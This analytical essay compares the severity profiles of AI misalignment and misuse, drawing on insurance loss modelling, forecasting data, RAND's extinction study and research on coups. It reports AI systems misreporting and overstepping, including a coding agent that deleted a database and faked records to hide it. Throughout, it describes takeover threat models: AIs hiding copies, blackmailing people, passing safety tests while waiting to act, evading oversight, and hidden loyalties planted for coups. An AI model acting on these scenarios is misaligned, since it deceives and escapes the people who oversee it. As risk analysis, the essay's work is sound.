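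The average of 35% deaths in Greenblatt's cases without extinction doesn't show how likely intermediate death tolls are, because it could come from a mix of takeovers that kill almost no one and takeovers that kill almost everyone. His figures for industrial expansion are more informative. He gives a 10% chance that expansion kills a large share of people but not everyone, and those cases add about 7 percentage points to expected deaths. This implies that about 70% of people die in them on average, well short of extinction.

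### Gradual loss of control

People might also lose control without any single AI system trying to take it. The first half of *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which AI improves faster at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than at pursuing what people really want. For example, police systems reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People correct the early problems, but the corrections also come to depend on AI that pursues measurable goals. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

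In the second half, some systems behave well only to gain influence. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few automated systems to fail, which disrupts others until people can't recover control. People could also lose control quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

Gradual disempowerment is a broader version of the same worry. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies these instead, they may have less reason to do so, even if every system does what its owner asks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a single decisive takeover from "accumulative" risks like this one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock brings it down.

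*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a related model in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to respond, and no AI has insatiable aims. AI still causes many separate harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. Bales argues that these harms could interact so that their combined effect is much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and could be an existential catastrophe. For example, disinformation would do more harm during an epidemic if it led people to refuse treatment. Bales does not estimate a probability and claims only that the possibility deserves more study.

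Several of Bales's harms are misuse, and they interact in a structural way, so the model is not about misuse alone or misalignment alone. It suggests that severity varies continuously and has a heavy tail, because harms that multiply one another produce more extreme totals than harms that add up.

A gradual process passes through intermediate levels of harm, but it may not stop at any of them. Suppose that people lose control in ten stages and have a 10% chance of halting the process at each one. About 35% of such processes reach the end, and the rest stop at various points. If people can halt the process only during the first three stages, about 73% reach the end, and the rest stop within those three stages. The second process is just as gradual as the first, but its outcomes are bimodal, because it either stops early or runs to the end.

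Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse course would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one lasting exception, in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China but Japan's AI systems remained under human control. Christiano agreed that the period between things going badly wrong and an open takeover by robots could be short, perhaps about a year.

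### Trade instead of revolt

Some critics think misaligned AI systems would have little reason to revolt. Their labour would be worth far more than people's, so they could become rich by selling it. Fighting is risky and expensive, and AIs would gain little from killing people too weak to threaten them. Theft would also weaken the property rights that protect AIs from one another. Younger workers don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because they will be old themselves one day, and today's AIs would have a similar reason to respect property because they will become obsolete.

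This argument is most persuasive when many AIs have different aims and none can be sure of winning. It is weaker if they can cooperate, because they could seize everything and divide it among themselves. Competition from newer AIs might also keep existing AIs from getting rich. People would eventually have little to trade, so their survival would depend on income from property or pensions and on AIs continuing to enforce the laws that protect it. Historically, weaker groups have often fared badly when stronger ones wanted their land.

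If the critics are right, there would be fewer violent takeovers, but people could still end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth and very little control. That would be close to total loss on the control scale, even if nobody died and everyone was richer than today. Trade between AIs and people also wouldn't prevent wars among the AIs. One proponent of the argument worries about a world war with robot armies, which could kill a large part of humanity even if no AI had set out to rule it.

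## Loss statistics compared with models of a deciding agent

Insurers mostly price harm by extrapolating from past losses, without considering what an agent wants or expects to get away with. People who expect harm from misuse to have a heavy tail tend to reason the same way. Those who expect harm from misalignment to be bimodal tend to reason about a decision-maker instead, because whether an AI system would revolt, wait or trade depends on its goals and expectations. Some of the contrast between the two severity profiles may therefore come from the choice of method.

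### How an actuary estimates losses

To price burglary insurance, an actuary fits one distribution to the number of claims in each past year and another to the sizes of the claims. The actuary then simulates a year by drawing a number of claims from the first distribution, drawing a size for each from the second and adding up the sizes, and repeats this thousands of times. The expected total for a year is the average number of claims times their average size, so 20 claims a year averaging $5,000 each would cost $100,000.

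The standard loss model in *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials* treats the total loss as a sum of independent losses, and *Dark Speculation* uses the same model for AI. It assumes that the number of claims does not affect their size. In practice, the actuary also needs past events to be comparable with future ones, and the process that produces them to be stable. To estimate losses larger than any on record, the actuary must also assume that small losses are informative about large ones.

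Hurricane Andrew showed in 1992 how badly that last assumption can fail. Before then, one rule of thumb was to double the largest past loss, according to The Actuary's *Insights*. Andrew cost insurers about $16 billion, far more than they had thought possible. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2000), which applies to American actuaries, warns that a record without a catastrophe may understate the risk. It tells actuaries to check how much their estimate changes when they include or exclude a single disaster, and to consider other data or models if past claims are not representative. For hurricanes, actuaries now mostly simulate many storms and calculate the wind speed and damage at each location.

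### When a quiet record is part of the plan

A model of a deciding agent starts from the agent's aims, its options and its beliefs about what would happen if it acted. A system may cause no incidents because it is waiting for a good enough chance of success, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that it is safe.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment lacks base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable dynamics, which are roughly what an actuary needs. He adds that when a model passes a safety test, the pass may be evidence of deception. This is true only if deceptive misaligned systems pass more often than well-aligned ones. It would be true, for example, if well-aligned systems passed 90% of the time, because they sometimes make honest mistakes, and a patient misaligned system always passed.

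| Kind of system | Probability before testing | Chance of passing each test | Probability after one pass | Probability after ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned | 80% | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| Misaligned and clumsy | 10% | 20% | 2% | about 0% |
| Misaligned and patient | 10% | 100% | 12% | 26% |

One pass lowers the total chance of misalignment from 20% to 14%. Ten passes raise it to 26%, because a well-aligned system would probably have made at least one mistake. If well-aligned systems never made mistakes, ten passes would leave the chance of misalignment at about 11%, because testing would have ruled out the clumsy systems but could not detect the patient ones.

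### A test with 100 events

Suppose 100 harmful events have occurred and none exceeded 1,000 units of harm. If each event independently has a chance p of exceeding 1,000 units, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^100. The last column of the table assumes that all three profiles seemed equally likely before these events.

| Severity profile | Chance that one event exceeds 1,000 units | Chance of this record | Probability of the profile afterwards |
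|---|---|---|---|
| Power law from one unit, alpha 0.5 | 3.2% | 4% | 2% |
| Small harm, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of total harm | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |
| Thin-tailed, with no disaster | almost zero | nearly 100% | 51% |

The record is strong evidence against this power law but barely helps distinguish between the other two profiles, even though one of them includes the end of humanity. It would take about 3,000 events without a disaster to make the thin-tailed profile 20 times as well supported as the one with total harm. If the profile with total harm were correct, a disaster would have a 95% chance of occurring before that much evidence accumulated.

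The record also doesn't rule out power laws in general. With an alpha of 1, the chance that an event exceeds 1,000 units is 1 in 1,000, so the record is exactly as likely as under the profile with total harm. With an alpha of 1.38, the value for terrorist attacks, the chance of seeing this record is 99%. The sizes of the 100 events would help to distinguish these curves, since a power law with an alpha of 1 should produce about ten events of at least ten units. But if total harm has a separate cause, the sizes of small failures don't show how likely total harm is.

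The test also assumes that the 1-in-1,000 chance is the same for every event. If a system is waiting to act until it is strong enough, even 3,000 early events without incident would be weak evidence that later ones will be safe.

### Insurers who model terrorists' choices

Research on misalignment models the choices of an adversary, and insurers have done the same for terrorism since soon after the September 11 attacks. In early 2002 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter published a study by John Major, and Insurance Journal (2002) quoted its point that storms don't change course after someone builds a seawall. In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, Major proposed borrowing game theory and search theory from wartime research.

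That September the catastrophe-modelling company RMS launched a terrorism model based on game theory. Insurance Journal (2002) named the mathematician Gordon Woo as its architect and reported that RMS had also consulted senior US officials. Woo explained the reasoning in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002). He argued that very large attacks would not arrive at a steady average rate, because security tightens after a success and terrorists may rationally lie low until it relaxes. In his simplest illustration, attacks succeed only while security is relaxed. If U is their yearly rate during those periods and V is the rate at which strict security relaxes, the long-run number of attacks per year is

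UV / (U + V)

Suppose that after an attack, security takes ten years on average to relax, and the next successful attack takes another two. Attacks then come every 12 years on average. At a steady rate, the chance of an attack would be 8% every year. In Woo's model, it is about 2% in the year after an attack and rises towards 10% a year the longer there is no new attack. A long gap since the last attack is therefore a reason for more concern, much as it is with a patient AI.

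The size of attacks also depends on the attackers' aims. Woo thought that al-Qaeda's attacks before September 11 would have been skewed towards heavy losses, because it preferred bigger targets and had time to plan. A group that wanted publicity without mass killing would have little use for highly lethal weapons. A strategic model of misuse therefore need not produce a power law.

Sometimes, though, it produces a formula that could have come from loss statistics. Woo ranked possible targets by city tier, C, and type, T, and derived the probability of an attack on each from how terrorists would respond to its value and defences:

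log P = a − b₁C − b₂T

Each step down either ranking cuts the probability by a constant factor. Woo compares this with the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which describes how earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. He would estimate b₁ and b₂ from past attacks, and from expert judgement where data are sparse.

By 2013 the model had more data on foiled plots. Woo told Congress in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling* (2013) that the authorities would stop 26% of plots by one person, 60% of plots by three and 95% of plots by ten. Each extra plotter cuts the chance of escaping detection by about a quarter, because every contact could give the plot away. Woo concluded that American terrorism insurance is in effect insurance against the failure of counter-terrorism. He expected very large losses to be rare but saw no upper limit on their size. If AI let one person do the work of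 ten, these figures suggest that a plot that would otherwise take ten people would have a 74% chance of escaping detection instead of 5%.

Insurers receive the results in the same form as for natural disasters. RMS's *Quantifying US Terrorism Risk* covers 35 types of attack and reports losses as exceedance probabilities. Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that when another company's model put Washington in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator objected that there was too little data to quantify human behaviour. Woo himself acknowledged that any such calculation involves subjective probabilities. Insurers kept using the models, and *Assessing the nature and role of terrorism risk models* (2023) describes three main ones on the market.

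### AI failures as insurable losses

Insurance researchers have begun applying loss statistics to AI, including to misalignment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists alignment failures among the ordinary hazards of AI agents. Its example is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing and then faked about 4,000 records to hide the damage.

The paper compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The fall appeared in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two data series. But the comparison has only three yearly data points, and the incident index combines real harm with unproven lawsuits and misuse that companies blocked. It also doesn't measure how severe the incidents were.

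For severity, the paper relies on examples. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI statements that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were suing AI companies over deaths. The paper cites these cases as a sign that the tail is getting thicker, but they are weak evidence of that, because the largest loss tends to grow as losses become more numerous, even when the distribution of severity stays the same. The incident index rose about 3.8-fold in two years, which alone would typically make the largest loss about 3.8 times as big under a power law with alpha 1, and about 14 times as big with alpha 0.5. A better reason to expect a thicker tail is that AI systems can now do more damage, for example by finding unknown security flaws in every major operating system.

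Rapid progress also undermines the assumption of a stable process. The paper notes that the length of the tasks an agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a system could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. The paper therefore proposes supplementing claims data with tests of the current system. Trials under normal conditions would provide an estimate of how often it fails, and deliberate attempts to break it would show how bad a failure could be. The premium would depend on those estimates, on how much the customer uses AI, and on the chance of many claims at once.

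Insurers have priced a new technology with little data before. Early nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. But a reactor doesn't behave differently because it is being inspected, and an AI system might. If Navaie is right about deception, testing will work for ordinary mistakes but be least reliable for a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause harm.

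The paper predicts that private insurers will provide almost no cover for catastrophes above about $50 billion, including loss of control, and proposes leaving most of that cover to governments. Its loss statistics therefore apply to the lower end of the severity range, where people who expect harm from misalignment to be bimodal also expect many minor failures.

Even there, comparable events are hard to find. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that an unrestricted general-purpose agent can't be insured as a single product, because the same model might be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic at a bank. They propose insuring individual tasks within a defined role, using a log of what the agent did. Insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents, so they tested their method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Its average pricing error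 was $569 a task, compared with $17,700 when every customer was charged the same. However, they wrote the rules that generated the simulated losses, so real claims could be much harder to predict.

### Combining fitted losses with an argued extreme

Actuaries already have a way to use both methods. In the Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses in Future Cost Estimates* (2024), a proposed revision of the 2000 standard, one option is to use past claims for losses up to a cap and a catastrophe model for the excess. Where no reliable model exists, actuaries can work through particular scenarios. A simple way to write such a mixture is

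P(X ≥ x) = (1 − q) B(x) + q E(x)

B is the exceedance probability for ordinary events, which analysts fit to data. E is the exceedance probability for extreme events, and q is the share of events that are extreme. Analysts have to derive E and q from an argument about causes, such as a model of an attacker's steps or of an AI's reasons to act.

Suppose ordinary events average ten units of harm and a disaster causes ten million. If the probability q that an event is a disaster is 1 in 1,000, disasters account for 99.9% of the expected harm. A record of 100 events without a disaster does little to narrow down q, because such a record would have at least a 5% chance of occurring for any q up to about 3%. Expected harm per event could be anywhere from ten units to about 300,000, depending almost entirely on the argument for q.

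Xu and colleagues use a similar mixture for a failure that strikes every customer at once. Suppose such a failure has a 1% chance in a year and would cost $100,000 per customer, while ordinary losses average $100. The expected loss is about $1,100 per customer. Selling more policies averages out the ordinary losses, but the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $9,900. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reinsurance, exclusions, government support or limits on cover.

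The choice of extreme events also determines the shape of the profile. An analyst who fits a curve to minor AI failures and adds only a complete takeover will get two clusters regardless of the data. Adding the trillion-dollar failures that people contain, which Carlsmith considers more likely than takeovers, would partly fill the gap between the clusters. Similarly, combining everyday fraud with only Righetti's engineered epidemics would create a gap in the misuse profile.

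## An adversary that adapts compared with a weapon released once

Righetti's engineered epidemic and a complete AI takeover both belong at the extreme end of a severity profile. Several writers on existential risk think the AI is much more likely to finish what it starts, because it can change its plan when people respond and a virus can't. If so, misalignment has a higher escalation probability than at least some kinds of misuse. The argument has four steps:

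1. A catastrophe short of extinction leaves survivors, who isolate themselves, treat the sick, hide or fight back.
2. A bomb, a poison or a pathogen can't plan around what the survivors do, so their response limits the harm.
3. A hostile AI can watch the response, change its methods, look for the survivors and stop them from rebuilding.
4. Great harm from a hostile AI is therefore more likely to become total than equally great harm from a weapon released once.

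Thorstad's example of the second step is that simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut Covid-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020.

On the third step, Grey and Segerie point out that other technologies don't actively resist attempts to limit the harm they do. Toby Ord describes how an AI might do so in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*. His AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, so that one can continue if people remove the original. It then takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. It is then as powerful as a rich criminal underworld but "much harder to eliminate".

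Murphy (2021), in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, applies the argument to the last survivors. He thinks even a pandemic that killed billions would almost certainly miss some people in bunkers, on submarines and among the world's 100 to 200 uncontacted peoples, and that they could rebuild civilisation over many generations. But he says, without explaining how, that a malevolent superintelligence "could probably hunt everyone down".

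*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence that help to show how adaptation adds to the risk. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. Suppose that 10% of the disasters that get past prevention also get past the response, and that 10% of those then overcome resilience. A disaster that gets past prevention then has a 1% chance of ending in extinction. But an adversary that has defeated the response probably has skills that would also help it against the survivors. If those skills raise its chance of overcoming resilience to 50%, the 1% rises to 5%.

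### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examines whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for one that would prove them wrong. They examined whether an AI could succeed if it tried to kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

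They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The study could neither establish that pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

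The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and said it might refute their hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would contribute.

They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of causing it, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while it prepared, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last is necessary because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to keep killing people after that.

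The pathogen scenario supports the argument about adaptation, since the initial release leaves survivors and only an actor that keeps attacking can reach them. The study adds that such an actor could combine methods, so a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres followed. The heating scenario is evidence against the argument, because it suggests that a weapon released once can leave no survivors if it changes the whole environment. The attacker would have to plan and hide for a long time beforehand, but the gases would then stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and affect everyone without anyone making further decisions.

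The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a superintelligence doesn't have to limit itself to three methods people have thought of. One reader reasonably answered that critics should then suggest a fourth.

The group's better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill later. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. The Dutch also faced an invading army, and an AI would need some equivalent. But an AI that gained lasting control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, without needing a single attack that reached everyone.

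### Remote survivors

Many participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament doubted that an AI would bother to drive humans extinct. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and Hadshar quotes teams who thought this almost impossible. About two million people live in the Sahara, and uncontacted tribes have perhaps 10,000 members. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have no reason to fear them. One team compared them to raccoons, which it thought an AI would not exterminate either.

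An AI's ability to find survivors raises the escalation probability only if it has a reason to look for them. But an AI could also kill remote people as a side effect, without looking for them. Another team imagined an AI that reduced the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar scenario in which industry boils the oceans. RAND's conclusion that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it applies to the three scenarios it studied, which don't include these side effects.

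Despite the objection, the superforecasters in the tournament thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely to approach extinction than one from disease or nuclear war. The table shows their median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Implied escalation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural events other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
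| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The figure for AI is about 14 times the figure for engineered pathogens, as we would expect if the argument about adaptation is right. The second row is a reason for caution, because asteroids and volcanoes don't adapt either. The comparison is also rough, because the questions about pathogens came from a separate survey after the tournament and the AI forecasts include misuse.

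Remote survivors hardly matter on the control scale, so the objection is a good reason to lower estimates of extinction but not of takeover.

### Human attackers and viruses also change

The argument compares an AI with a weapon, but weapons are usually used by human attackers, who adapt. In February 2024 an international police operation seized servers from the ransomware group LockBit, which had a new site running within a week. The Taliban fought a much richer enemy for 20 years and won. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo turned to nerve gas after failing to make an anthrax weapon. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite the cult as an example of a group with near-apocalyptic beliefs, and they expect such groups to be rare.

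A commenter on Murphy's post made the same point about engineered pandemics. People who could make an apocalyptic pathogen might also prepare their own bunkers, wait, and then "finish the job" with ordinary weapons. Righetti's model leaves out these later attacks because it counts only deaths from the epidemic. The omission probably matters little for his lone attackers, since five people could not conquer or kill many survivors, but it would matter more if the attacker were a state.

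Viruses also evolve, and new variants can evade immunity and be harder to control, but evolution doesn't direct them towards the last survivors. Natural selection favours the strains that spread best, which are not necessarily the deadliest. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains soon became dominant because their hosts lived longer and infected more rabbits. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

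Software that people direct can also persist. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, searched networks for particular industrial controllers, altered their programs and sent false readings to the monitoring systems, all by following rules its makers had written. A modern AI agent could look for another way in when defenders blocked the first, whether it was serving a criminal or pursuing its own aim.

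Carl Shulman said that a rebellion would fail against an AI that already controlled a territory, and also against human authorities who misused the same technology. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why survivors could not resist an AI as the Taliban and the Vietcong had resisted the United States. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical and legal constraints and concern for their reputation had kept them from crushing the insurgents. Such an AI, he said, could watch people through billions of phones and use satellites to find anyone without one.

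### What an AI needs to keep going

An AI that kills most people also kills the people who keep it running. In one scenario from a RAND study, drones spray a virus on whole populations. According to the study, after enough deaths the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

This can severely limit escalation. Suppose an attack kills 90% of humanity and each later attack kills 90% of the survivors. It would take six more attacks to leave fewer than 5,000 people. If the AI has a 90% chance of still being able to act before each of these, it has about a 53% chance of carrying out all six. If its chance before each attack is 50%, its chance of carrying out all six is under 2%. The AI's position might be worst just after the first attack, when most engineers have died and the robots that could replace them may not exist.

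Shulman thinks an AI could get round this with a "seed", a set of isolated facilities with the equipment to rebuild industry after a war. The seed would have to make new parts faster than the old ones wore out. With today's technology it would need to be very large, because making computer chips depends on long supply chains. The AI would probably have to invent more compact methods first. A backup copy on a hard disk can do nothing without a working computer. The largest models also need many specialised chips, and big server farms are easy to identify. Shulman therefore expects a rogue AI to be most vulnerable early on, although it could make smaller versions of itself for particular jobs.

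Dependence on people also affects what an AI would want to do. Until it had a seed of industry that it could maintain itself, killing most of humanity would destroy what it needs to keep running, so a calculating system would avoid it. Once it had that seed, it would lose this reason to hold back. Shulman adds that the threat of mutual destruction might not deter such an AI, because it may not care whether individual copies survive. Whether the harm is limited or total could therefore depend on whether AI can already maintain its own industry.

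In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The OpenAI agent that went unnoticed for days in July shows that some of this is already possible for short periods, though it still ran on hardware that people powered and repaired.

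Defenders can use AI too. Some forecasters in the tournament expected AI to speed up countermeasures to biological weapons, though vaccines would still take time to produce in quantity. Shulman points out that AI systems plotting under human supervision would have a harder task than any human conspirators, because training pushes them to produce whatever people rate highly, including good plans for stopping a robot revolt. This advantage depends on people keeping control of the computers that train and monitor AI. In his takeover scenario, people have already lost that control without noticing, and the AI systems they rely on for defence are working against them.

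The escalation probability rises when an attacker can keep acting and has enough resources to survive the response and reach the people who are left. A misaligned agent on a few stolen servers has little ability to do this. A government with an army, its own power stations and obedient AI has far more. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks the debate should be about what AI can do, because an AI able to seize control is dangerous both when it is misaligned and when a bad actor controls it. The attacker's aim still affects how far the harm goes. Most people who would risk the collapse of civilisation would make no extra effort to kill the last survivors, and a conqueror usually wants subjects. Human attackers therefore have a reason to stop short of extinction, though this doesn't deter them from seeking permanent control.

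## AI-enabled seizure of permanent power

The worst plausible outcome of misuse may be a dictatorship that nobody can remove, which ranks with a takeover by misaligned AI on the control scale. Seizing power is also the form of misuse least likely to succeed only in part, because people who try to take over a government usually end up either running it or in prison.

### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

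Today even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the country, and workers to produce what the government taxes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI more capable than people would remove the need for this cooperation, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy.

If a coup needs 20 officers to obey an illegal order, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. A head of state could avoid this problem by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the head of state. This could happen openly, for ordinary reasons such as saving money or keeping up with a rival's army.

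The head of an AI company would have to work in secret. Once AI does most of the company's research, they could tell the systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and few employees would need to know. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army might then test and buy robots that run on one of these successors, and the robots would behave normally until the day of the coup. This would be a treacherous turn on behalf of a person, so good test results would be as little reassurance as they are with a misaligned AI that behaves well until it can seize power.

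A few people could also keep the best models to themselves. They would then have better strategic advice, weapon designs, propaganda and hacking than anyone else, which they could use to strengthen their position until a coup was likely to succeed.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid such uses, audit their models for hidden loyalties and share the best models with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A plotter who controlled only one supplier's robots might then have to fight another supplier's. That would make a coup less likely to succeed, but it could turn a quick coup into a civil war.

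### Why an attempt usually succeeds or fails outright

Coup plotters have little reason to back down once their attempt is public, because two groups can't both command the same army for long and plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death. Bystanders tend to join whichever side looks likely to win, which can turn a small lead into a large one. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) mentions Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt failed because he couldn't win support throughout the army.

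AI could make the outcome of a coup attempt more extreme. If 20 officers decide separately whether to obey, a few would probably refuse, and the coup might stall. If copies of one model command all 20 units, the units are likely to all obey or all refuse.

Powell and Thyne compiled a standard dataset of coups, which they define as illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a longer list that also includes conspiracies. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, collected data on self-coups, in which a sitting leader unconstitutionally stays in power beyond the legal term.

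| Record | Period | Events | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, coups | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |
| Zhu, self-coups | 1945–2023 | 83 | 64 | 77% |

About half of overt attempts therefore succeed, though that share depends partly on how success is defined. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure. They exclude conspiracies because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression, which is a reason to distrust the 41% figure.

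Self-coups succeed more often than other coups, as expected, since the plotter already runs the government. This matters for AI because a president who replaces soldiers with loyal machines is preparing a self-coup.

Most coups kill few people, and Powell and Thyne describe most attempts as bloodless. They found 38 of their coups in a leading dataset of armed conflicts, which only includes conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths, so perhaps one attempt in 12 is that deadly. Some attempts lead to much more harm later. A coup in Bangladesh in 1975 set off 25 years of violence, and after a coup failed in Turkey in July 2016, the government arrested more than 50,000 people, according to Pew Research Center (2017). Even a failed coup can therefore strengthen a ruler's grip on power.

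### How long the winners kept power

A successful coup does not always lead to permanent rule. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed a leader durably, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute much of this change to international pressure. This is only modest reassurance about AI-enabled coups, because other countries would find it harder to pressure a government with the world's best AI and an army that runs on it.

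Leaders who take power by force also risk being removed by force. Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in 1979 and again in 1981, and then had to suppress three more coup attempts. In *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, an earlier draft of a chapter in Zhu's thesis, leaders lasted an average of about 5.4 years after a coup and 10.8 years after a self-coup. The finished thesis found no significant difference between the two groups after excluding leaders who lasted less than 180 days. Regime type mattered more. Leaders of military regimes, and of regimes built around one person, were more likely to lose power than leaders of dominant-party regimes.

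A regime can outlive its leader, so the tenure of leaders understates how long regimes last. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) write that "all political regimes eventually die." They identified more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other polities from 1789 to 2016. Even if all 197 had existed for the whole period, the average regime would have lasted less than 24 years.

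That average can understate how long people live under dictatorship, because one dictatorship can follow another. Djuve and colleagues define a regime as the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, so they count the ten or so weeks between the shah of Iran's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

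### What would make a regime permanent

Every government in the historical record depended on people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes how better surveillance, stronger tools of persuasion, and an automated economy that rewards central control could reinforce one another and make authoritarian control more stable than ever before. An autocrat could then detect opposition earlier and would no longer need the opponents' work.

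Reducing the risk of collapse isn't enough to make a regime permanent. The table compares invented regimes that face different yearly risks of falling.

| Yearly risk of falling | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 0.6% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% every year | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5% at first, halving every decade | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Every regime eventually falls if its risk of falling stays constant, however small, but some last forever if that risk keeps shrinking fast enough. In the last row, 54% fall within 20 years, 10% fall later and 36% never do. Most regimes in that row therefore either fall early or last forever, even though the risk changes gradually.

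The argument for permanence depends on whether AI could keep reducing every major cause of regime collapse. Djuve and colleagues found that the most common causes were coups and changes that the rulers themselves guided. Loyal AI guards would help against coups, but they would not stop a ruler from having second thoughts or an heir from having different goals. A ruler could try to prevent that by giving the AI systems fixed goals and the power to enforce them after the ruler's death. The regime would then depend on those goals staying the same through every repair and upgrade.

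Foreign enemies are harder to eliminate. Tanzania's army removed Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, and a country with better AI could do the same to an automated dictatorship. To stay in power permanently, a regime has to deter or conquer the rest of the world.

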